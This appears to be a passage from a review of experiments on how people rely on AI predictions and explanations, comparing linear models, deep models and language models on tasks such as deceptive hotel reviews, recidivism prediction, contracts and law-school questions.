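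The students also disagreed with the model when a weight went against their intuition. In the ICPSR model, a violent offence counted towards a prediction that the defendant would keep the terms of release, and one student thought it should do the opposite. Liu and colleagues suspect that people charged with serious crimes behave carefully because they have more to lose. Interactive weights let a participant change the offence from "drug" to "violent" and see exactly how the prediction changes, but they don't explain why the weight has that sign, which may be what the participant wants to know.

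In both defendant tasks of the main experiment, people who had interactive help throughout were significantly more likely than people with static help to call the help useful during the test. There was no significant difference in the biographies task. Interactive help didn't significantly improve accuracy over static help in any task, and it didn't make people less likely to accept wrong predictions. In the ICPSR task, the group with interactive help throughout accepted the most wrong predictions, though not significantly more than the group with static help. People in the interactive groups also took longer, with a median of about 12 minutes compared with 7.

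On younger ICPSR defendants, the differences between the six groups were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.18). The best group had interactive training and no help in the test. The group that kept the interactive screen during the test did slightly worse than the model. If the pattern is real, it could mean that people do better when they learn from a model and then work without it.

After the test, participants in the defendant tasks named the three features that had most influenced their own decisions. In the ICPSR task, people with interactive help named age and type of offence more often than people with static help, and prior convictions less often. In the COMPAS task, those with interactive help named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that interactive explanations may reinforce people's biases, and say that a model for real use should not include race or gender.

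Their concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers acknowledge that people who named race may have learned it from the model, because race was one of the three features most strongly correlated with reoffending in the COMPAS data. People may also remember a feature better after changing it on a screen, whether or not it affected their decisions. The clearest sign of a poor influence is in the ICPSR task, where people with interactive help were less likely to name each of the three features most correlated with the outcome, all of which concern a defendant's record.

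*Empowering Humans with Machines* (Liu, 2024) reprints this study and then covers other kinds of help, such as showing people past cases that a person would judge to be similar.

### Equal accuracy as the missing condition

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, offered a different explanation for the gap. They noticed that in earlier experiments, including both hotel-review studies and the apartment study, the model was much more accurate than people. People may then make nearly all the model's mistakes and many more, which leaves them little to correct. They should have a better chance of improving on the model when the two are about equally accurate.

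To test this, the researchers measured how well people did alone and then selected questions on which a model did about as well. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews were positive, with 50 beer reviews in one and 50 book reviews in the other. The third task used 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each group.

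The results were much better than in the hotel-review experiments. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82 per cent right and the model got 84, while people who saw the model's prediction and confidence got 89. On the LSAT questions, people alone got about 58 per cent right, the model got 65, and people with the same help got about 70. On the book reviews, the help improved people's score by only about 2 per cent, but they still did better than the model.

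Showing explanations was not significantly better than showing only the prediction and its confidence, even when an expert wrote the explanations. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The main study used RoBERTa, a deep model closely related to BERT, and explained its judgements of reviews with LIME. A pilot using logistic regression, a linear model, with highlights from its exact weights had given the same results, so exact weights were no better at getting people to rely on the model only when it was right.

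The confidence score may explain most of the improvement on the beer reviews. When Bansal and colleagues divided the 50 reviews at the median confidence, the model was right on 24 of the 25 with higher confidence and only 18 of the 25 with lower confidence. Suppose someone follows the model on the first 25 and decides alone on the rest, with the usual accuracy of 82 per cent. That person would get

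(24 + 0.82 × 25) / 50 = 0.89

or 89 per cent right, which is what people with this help actually scored. Some participants described this strategy. One wrote, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." (Marvin was the model's name on screen.) The calculation assumes that people are equally good at both halves of the reviews, and few participants reported such a strict rule, so the exact match is partly luck. It does show that people could beat the model by this much without understanding its reasons.

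### What the two studies say together

The ICPSR task with younger defendants is close to an ideal test of the equal-accuracy hypothesis. People's accuracy was within a point of the model's, a smaller gap than on the beer reviews, yet people with the model's help did not do significantly better than the model alone. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparable accuracy isn't enough for people with help to outperform the model, and Bansal and colleagues agree. On the book reviews, the model's mistakes overlapped with people's more than on the other two tasks, and people gained least from its help.

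However, overlapping mistakes can't be the whole explanation for the younger defendants. On the reconstructed figures, someone who always picked the right side when people and the model disagreed would get about 70 per cent right, 15 points more than either alone. The difficulty was picking the right side. If two predictors are equally accurate and nothing else is known about the case, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree, so combining them is no better than using either alone. To do better, people need some clue about which one to believe in a given case.

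Bansal and colleagues gave participants clues about when the model tended to be wrong by showing its confidence and revealing the correct answer after every question. Participants also earned a large bonus for scoring above 90 per cent, which they could not do by copying the model, since it was right 84 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues showed the predicted label without a confidence score, and they describe revealing correct answers only in the training phase. The linear SVM's scores could have provided a rough measure of confidence, although they may be misleading for defendants unlike any in the training data.

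The tasks also differ in how easily people can spot a wrong prediction. Most people can tell whether a beer review is positive, so they would recognise a mistake. Liu and colleagues point out that such a task is closer to emulating human judgement than to discovering a pattern in the world. Bansal and colleagues also kept only unambiguous reviews so that each would have a clear right answer, which probably made the model's errors easier to spot. People can't recognise a wrong prediction about a defendant this way, because the answer depends on something that hasn't happened yet.

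A proper test of the hypothesis would vary the model's accuracy while keeping the task the same, and neither study did this. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that people and models together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the model, which suggests that people's skill may matter more than whether the two are equally good. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) comes closer to a test within a single task, in which people labeled blood vessels as flowing or stalled. The benefit of the AI's recommendations depended on how accurate a person was compared with the AI, and on how accurate people believed the AI to be compared with themselves.

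Another approach is to design the advice around people's own decisions. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), 1,083 people made hiring decisions with different kinds of recommendation. Those who saw ordinary predictions did no better than people alone or the algorithm alone. Those who saw recommendations designed to complement their own judgement made the best choice 81.6 per cent of the time, significantly more often than people alone or the algorithm alone. With a version that should in theory have worked even better, people made the best choice 80.1 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

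## Whether findings from linear models hold for deep models and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from linear SVMs and small price formulas, but many people now take advice from language models, so researchers who want to know how people use AI have good reason to study those models. A language model gives its reasons in fluent prose and can answer follow-up questions, but it has no short list of weights to show on screen. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which general users found a language model's retelling of a SHAP explanation more convincing than the SHAP explanation alone in 93 per cent of cases. The retelling also greatly improved their understanding of the model, but it did not affect whether they agreed with the model's decisions.

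Newer models can also be far more accurate. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Flan-T5-3B to check legal claims against contracts. Its average F1 score on the claims that a contract supports or contradicts was 24.5 points above the best published result, which came from BERT. (F1 combines the share of a model's assignments to a class that are correct with the share of that class's cases that the model finds.) They argue that on some tasks it has only now become sensible to team people up with a model. They say that nobody should choose a worse model when a better one is available and affordable, which is an argument against using an SVM when BERT could be used.

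Language models can also contradict themselves from one answer to the next, which an alert user can take as a warning. Linear models can't make this kind of mistake because they always give the same case the same score.

### What a linear model isolates

A defender of linear models can reply that they show how people handle exact explanations, which currently don't exist for language models. A language model explains its answer by producing more text, which may not describe how it reached the answer. The text may even come from another model. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 model answered the questions and V3 wrote the explanations afterwards. If people decide badly with such explanations, the text may have misdescribed the model or been too persuasive, or people may not have read it.

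Asking a language model for a different kind of explanation can change its prediction. Marusich and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same facts about the same people and varied only the last instruction, which asked for a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The prediction changed with the instruction for 2 of 58 people in one dataset and 3 of 58 in the other, and the researchers had to drop those cases. With a linear model, they could have changed how the explanations were presented without changing any predictions.

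The claim about accuracy also depends on the task. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) tested four language models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the 1,600 hotel reviews without training them on any. They classified between 55 and 67 per cent correctly. Their F1 scores for deceptive reviews were between 0.30 and 0.59, compared with 0.88 for a logistic regression on single words. The paper calls the language models no better than random guessing, which is too harsh, since guessing would get 50 per cent right. The F1 scores are low because the models labelled few reviews deceptive and found only 19 to 48 per cent of the fakes. Ott's student judges also tended to judge reviews genuine.

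The four language models were small, cheap ones from 2025, and larger ones might do better. BERT beat the SVM after training on labelled reviews, so the language models may have done worse mainly because they lacked such training. But someone who pasted a hotel review into any of the four would have got worse advice than from a linear model.

### Which results can be compared

Experiments on linear models, deep models and language models often measure reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies measure only whether the final decision follows correct advice and departs from wrong advice. Another ten also use the answer people gave before they saw the advice. They report relative AI reliance, which is how often people with a wrong first answer switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance, which is how often people with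 a right first answer keep it against wrong advice. The other two assess whether the AI's influence helps or harms people's decisions.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Two groups each see 100 wrong predictions on a task with two possible answers, and each group ends up agreeing with 75 of them:

| | Already shared the model's error | Right at first, then switched | Right at first and stayed | Over-reliance | Relative self-reliance |
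|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 5 | 25 | 75% | 25/30 = 83% |
| Group B | 20 | 55 | 25 | 75% | 25/80 = 31% |

The advice misled group B badly and group A hardly at all, but the two groups look the same in a study that records only final answers. The 2019 hotel-review experiment and the one by Marusich and colleagues both recorded only final answers. Their results can be compared on final accuracy, how far that was from the model's accuracy, and how often people were right when the model was right and when it was wrong.

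Raees and Papangelis add that 20 of the 22 studies used novices and 7 used simulated AI, so results may not be comparable even when the measures are identical. Nearly all this work also uses questions with a fixed right answer. People often ask language models for a plan or a letter, which can be partly good, and the review found hardly any research on how to measure reliance on such output. The comparisons that follow therefore cover language models only when they classify cases or answer questions.

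### The assisted gap

People with a linear model's help usually do worse than the model alone. To see whether legal workers would do the same with a deep model, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues gave them non-disclosure agreements and, for each one, a claim that the agreement might support, contradict or not mention. Participants had seven minutes per claim and judged up to six. Between 35 and 40 people tried each of five versions of the screen, and the assisted gap is in F1 points:

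| What people had | Assisted gap |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction and confidence, on request after a delay | 17.0 |
| The same, with a "don't know" option, a role to play and an invented work record | 18.5 |
| The same, with the right answer after each decision | 10.7 |
| The same, with highlighted words before a second guess | 9.6 |
| The same, with influential training examples instead of highlights | 10.0 |

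In every version, people did at least 9.5 points worse than the model. Telling them the right answers seems to have helped most, and the two kinds of explanation made little further difference.

As on the hotel reviews, people fell short of the model because they overrode more correct predictions than wrong ones. Flan-T5 was wrong on 11.3 per cent of the test claims. With highlights, people were right on 87.0 per cent of the claims it got right and 14.8 per cent of those it got wrong. Per 100 claims, they lost about 11.5 correct answers and recovered about 1.7, which left them roughly 10 behind the model. On the hotel reviews, people shown the linear SVM's prediction and highlights lost 17.9 correct answers per 100 reviews and recovered 3.4.

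Unlike in the hotel-review experiments, people in the first three versions of the contract study chose whether to see each prediction. They looked at predictions for only 3.3 to 3.8 of their six claims, so some of the correct predictions they "rejected" were ones they never saw. No group in the main study worked entirely without the model, so we can't tell how much it helped. In a small trial, all five people correctly judged a claim about a short agreement, and four correctly judged one about a long agreement. The task may be easy for people with enough time, which would make it unlike spotting fake reviews.

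Some of the shortfall on hotel reviews may come from the subject, deception, rather than the type of model. PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* describes an experiment in which people with an accurate lie detector did worse than the detector alone. The researchers suggest that people overrate their ability to spot lies and hesitate to accuse anyone of lying. Labeling a review deceptive also accuses its writer of lying, though not in person.

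A clear exception comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2026 paper that used law-school admission questions. People who saw only the AI's prediction got 48.5 per cent right. With an explanation written by a language model they got 72.5 per cent, and with an expert's explanation 55.5 per cent. The published rates also reveal how good the AI was. People with the language model's explanations were right on 89.2 per cent of the questions that the AI got right and 47.5 per cent of those it got wrong, so if m is the AI's accuracy,

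0.892 × m + 0.475 × (1 − m) = 0.725

which makes m 60 per cent. The figures for the other groups give the same value. People who saw only the prediction therefore did 11.5 points worse than the AI, while people with the language model's explanations did 12.5 points better.

The prediction was equally accurate in all these groups, so the explanations probably caused the difference. They may have worked because a reader can check an argument about a logic question against the text of the question, while nothing in a hotel review confirms that "Chicago" is a sign of deception.

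### More reliance without better judgement

In the hotel-review experiment with the linear SVM, people followed the model more when the screen showed randomly chosen highlights or even a stated accuracy of 50 per cent. Marusich and colleagues tested whether written explanations have a similar effect. Each of their 320 participants made 20 decisions, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether a person in American census data earned above a certain amount. GPT-4o had predicted the answers from the same facts, without training examples, and was right in about 67 to 76 per cent of cases. A quarter of the participants saw only its prediction. The rest also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot. Everyone learned the right answer after each decision.

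The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). But people followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). The persuasive explanation had a similar effect that was not significant, and the extremely persuasive one had a smaller effect. Marusich and colleagues had expected reliance to keep rising as the explanations became more persuasive, and suggest that people found the most extreme version unconvincing.

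The researchers separated correct from wrong predictions and found that reliance on the wrong ones had risen at least as much as reliance on the correct ones. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier work on language models in which explanations also raised reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. In that work, sources that people could verify reduced over-reliance on wrong answers.

The hotel-review participants became more accurate when they followed the SVM more, while GPT-4o's users did not. This needn't mean that prose is worse than highlights. On a task with two answers, someone who follows an extra 10 per cent of predictions without regard to whether they are right gains

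10 × (2m − 1) points

where m is the model's accuracy. With an SVM at 87 per cent, that is 7.4 points. With GPT-4o at about 71 per cent, it is 4.2, and if the extra reliance falls mostly on wrong predictions the gain can disappear. The same habit can therefore look like a benefit with one model and like nothing at all with another.

The random highlights have no exact counterpart in this experiment, because GPT-4o wrote each explanation for a specific student. A closer test would show people an explanation written for a different student, or one that only restates the prediction at length. If those raised reliance as much as the real explanations did, the effect would depend little on the reasons given.

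### Catching the model's errors

The next table compares how often people were right when the model was right and when it was wrong. All figures are percentages except the assisted gap, which is in percentage points.

| Task and help | Model's accuracy | People right when model right | People right when model wrong | Assisted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, linear SVM's prediction and highlights | 87 | 79 | 26 | 14.5 |
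| Contracts, Flan-T5's prediction and confidence on request | about 89 | 76.0 | 28.1 | 17.0 (F1) |
| Contracts, with feedback and highlights added | about 89 | 87.0 | 14.8 | 9.6 (F1) |
| Law-school questions, prediction only | 60 | 62.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Law-school questions, with a language model's explanation | 60 | 89.2 | 47.5 | −12.5 |

People missed most of the errors in every row. The rows aren't fully comparable, because rejecting a wrong prediction about a hotel review leaves only the correct label, while rejecting one about a contract leaves two labels to choose from. The 26 per cent for hotel reviews is therefore a worse result than the similar figures below it.

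Language-model explanations for the law-school questions improved both rates, by 26.7 and 20 points. More copying can't explain this, because it would have lowered the second rate. The explanations evidently helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which exact highlights from the SVM barely did.

The contract figures for wrong predictions are very uncertain because they rest on few judgements. Each group made only about 220 judgements, and roughly 25 to 30 of those were on claims that the model got wrong. The published percentages fit counts as small as 7 of 26 with feedback alone and 4 of 27 with both feedback and highlights. A difference of three judgements is too small to show that highlights made people worse at catching errors.

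Some of the claims counted as model errors may have been mislabelled in the answer key. In a follow-up, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues gave 43 people only claims that the model had misjudged, and their F1 score was 34.2 per cent. One of the researchers then rechecked 29 of these judgements and judged the official answer wrong in 11. With the corrected answers, people's score on those 29 rose from 34.9 to 79.4 per cent. The recheck favoured the participants somewhat, because the researcher changed an answer only when agreeing with a participant's reasoning. Still, people may catch more errors than the main study suggests. The answer key for the hotel reviews is more reliable, at least for the fake ones.

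Confidence scores did not help with the contracts because Flan-T5's confidence did not correlate with whether its answers were correct, but in the beer-review experiment, low confidence was a useful warning. Neither the linear nor the deep experiments support a general rule about showing confidence scores unless one first checks that the scores correlate with correctness.

Marusich and colleagues found that 22 to 31 per cent of participants, depending on the screen, were more accurate than GPT-4o on the same cases. In the hotel-review experiment, which used an SVM, the share was only 8 per cent. But GPT-4o was also easier to beat by chance. A participant who rejected one prediction at random and copied the other 19 would beat GPT-4o about 29 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for the SVM. The higher share therefore doesn't show that people are better at spotting a language model's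 mistakes than an SVM's.

People can question a conversational model to find its errors, which they can't do with coloured words. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants could question GPT-3.5 about its answers. There was no evidence that they became more accurate than the model alone, but they moved towards its guess less when the guess was wrong. In 40 cases, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the correct answer by probing it in different ways. In another 20, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, although it had got the question wrong when the researchers prepared the materials.

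Contradictions are only a partial guide to a model's errors, however, because a model can also be consistently wrong. A linear model, for example, is always consistent but can still overprice a three-bathroom flat. Earlier work cited in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people notice whether a language model's responses are consistent more than whether they are correct.

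### Patterns stated in sentences

The students in the first "Chicago" study could memorise that a word signalled a deceptive review without seeing why. To supply the reasons, Qu and colleagues first trained logistic regressions on ten splits of the hotel reviews and kept the 30 words that were strong clues in every split. They then asked four language models what patterns might explain these words, and combined the replies into nine sentences. "Location", "street", "river" and "Michigan" became a sentence about genuine reviews mentioning specific locations and local landmarks, while "hotel", "Chicago" and "millennium" became one about deceptive reviews using generic terms and prominent place or brand names.

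A plausible sentence can still be false, so the researchers checked whether the nine sentences helped the language models themselves to judge reviews. All four improved, from an average accuracy of 62.8 per cent to 65.7. That is a small gain, but the source of the sentences mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 got these results with different sets:

| Where the sentences came from | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
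| No sentences | 66.9 |
| The model's prior knowledge | 59.9 |
| A sample of 60 labelled reviews | 62.7 |
| The linear model's strongest words | 69.6 |

Only the sentences based on the linear model's words did better than no sentences at all. Without those words to start from, the language model produced patterns that made its own judgements worse. Linear models can therefore also be used to find real clues, with little computation, which a language model can then put into words.

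The sentences also carry over to other cities better than a single word can. The word "Chicago" is useless as a clue in Houston reviews, but the habit of naming the city may still help. Qu and colleagues measured how well each review fitted each sentence by prompting a language model with the sentence and calculating the probability it assigned to the review's words. A classifier trained on Chicago reviews then correctly classified 74.0 per cent of reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles with single words, 71.7 per cent with the nine sentences alone and 77.9 per cent with both.

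People also improved in an experiment with 220 crowdworkers. Those who had the sentences were significantly better at detecting deception without a model's help than those who saw only the predictive words. Qu and colleagues summarise this result without giving the two accuracies, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The result fits the earlier finding that written guidelines helped people somewhat even when nothing was highlighted during the test.

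The researchers also interviewed eight people who had judged reviews with the model's prediction and highlighted words, both with and without the sentences. All eight were confused by the words alone. "I couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted," said one. With the sentences, they reasoned about patterns, and most accepted some and rejected others. Qu and colleagues conclude that the sentences supported "calibrated trust". Eight interviews can't establish that, because people may reject a true pattern as readily as a false one. To show calibration, the researchers would need to compare how often people followed correct and wrong predictions.

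Other researchers are automating the search for such patterns. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), AI agents propose hypotheses for several tasks, including detecting deceptive hotel reviews and predicting which of two headlines will get more clicks.

### Language models that read simple models

Some researchers now use language models in place of the people who would read a model's weights. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, wrote 200 tests in which GPT-4o sees a printed description of a fitted model and answers questions about it. If the description is

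y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

and the question is what the model predicts for x₀ = 2 with the other features at zero, the correct answer is 5.97. Other questions ask which feature matters most, or what input would produce a given output.

GPT-4o passed 69 per cent of the tests with an ordinary linear regression, 66 per cent with a small decision-tree model, and only 17 per cent with TabPFN, a neural network for tables. This supports linear models' reputation for being readable. But coding agents that designed new kinds of model for the study found one that scored 71 per cent and predicted nearly as accurately as TabPFN, so a linear model is no longer the obvious choice if the goal is readability to a language model.

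Singh and colleagues designed the tests to replace human experiments and didn't compare the scores with people's, which could be very different. A language model can work through a long formula, whereas many participants in the apartment experiments evidently didn't calculate a sum with two weights. Those experiments also showed that a high score on simulation tests doesn't mean better decisions.

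### Language models in place of participants

A more ambitious idea is to replace all the participants with language models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tried this with 14 models and five earlier human studies. The one on reliance was *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), in which people predicted incomes from personal details and professions from biographies. Feature-based explanations didn't improve people's decisions over having no AI, and led them to rely too much on wrong predictions. Explanations that showed similar examples reduced this over-reliance and helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone.

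Kenny and colleagues gave each language model the same kinds of help that people had received, then compared how the models and people ranked across conditions. On the income task, people had done best with examples, next best with no AI and worst with feature explanations. The rankings from all 14 language models correlated positively with this one, but only four matched it exactly, while nine swapped two neighbouring conditions and one had a tie. With only three conditions, a random ranking has an even chance of a positive correlation, so a positive correlation from any one model is weak evidence. For six of the 14 models, the margin of error around the correlation included negative values.

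The language models classified the biographies so accurately without help that advice could hardly improve their results, and Kenny and colleagues moved this task to an appendix. They warn that other text classification tasks may have the same problem. That would limit studies that use language models in place of people to test help with reading, because a model that doesn't need the help can't show whether people would benefit from it.

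The comparison covers only the order of the conditions because Kenny and colleagues don't expect the scores themselves to match. They show when the order will survive anyway. Suppose people score higher with explanation A than with B, and a language model's score is off by e(A) in one condition and e(B) in the other. The order is certain to stay the same if

|e(A) − e(B)| < the difference between people's two scores

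In the hotel-review experiment, for example, trained people got 72.8 per cent right with the SVM's weights and 64.9 per cent with LIME's highlights for BERT, a difference of 7.9 points. If a language model scored 10 points higher than these people with the SVM and 15 points higher with LIME, it would get 82.8 and 79.9 per cent, and the SVM would still rank first. If it scored 20 points higher with LIME instead of 15, it would get 84.9 per cent, and LIME would rank first.

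So stand-ins may help researchers choose which explanations to test on people, but they can't measure the assisted gap, because it depends on the scores themselves, which can be badly wrong. In the study of human and AI writing mentioned earlier, a language model in the participant's role did far better than real people given the same explanations. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), GPT-4o failed to reproduce people's biases and added its own, so the simulation and the human experiment led to different findings.

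The results also depend on how researchers set up the simulated participant. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) lists the persona, prompt wording, option order and response format among the things that change a simulated person's behaviour. It concludes that researchers who want to make claims about people have to demonstrate that the simulated behaviour matches human behaviour. For a new kind of explanation, that means running the experiment with people at least once.
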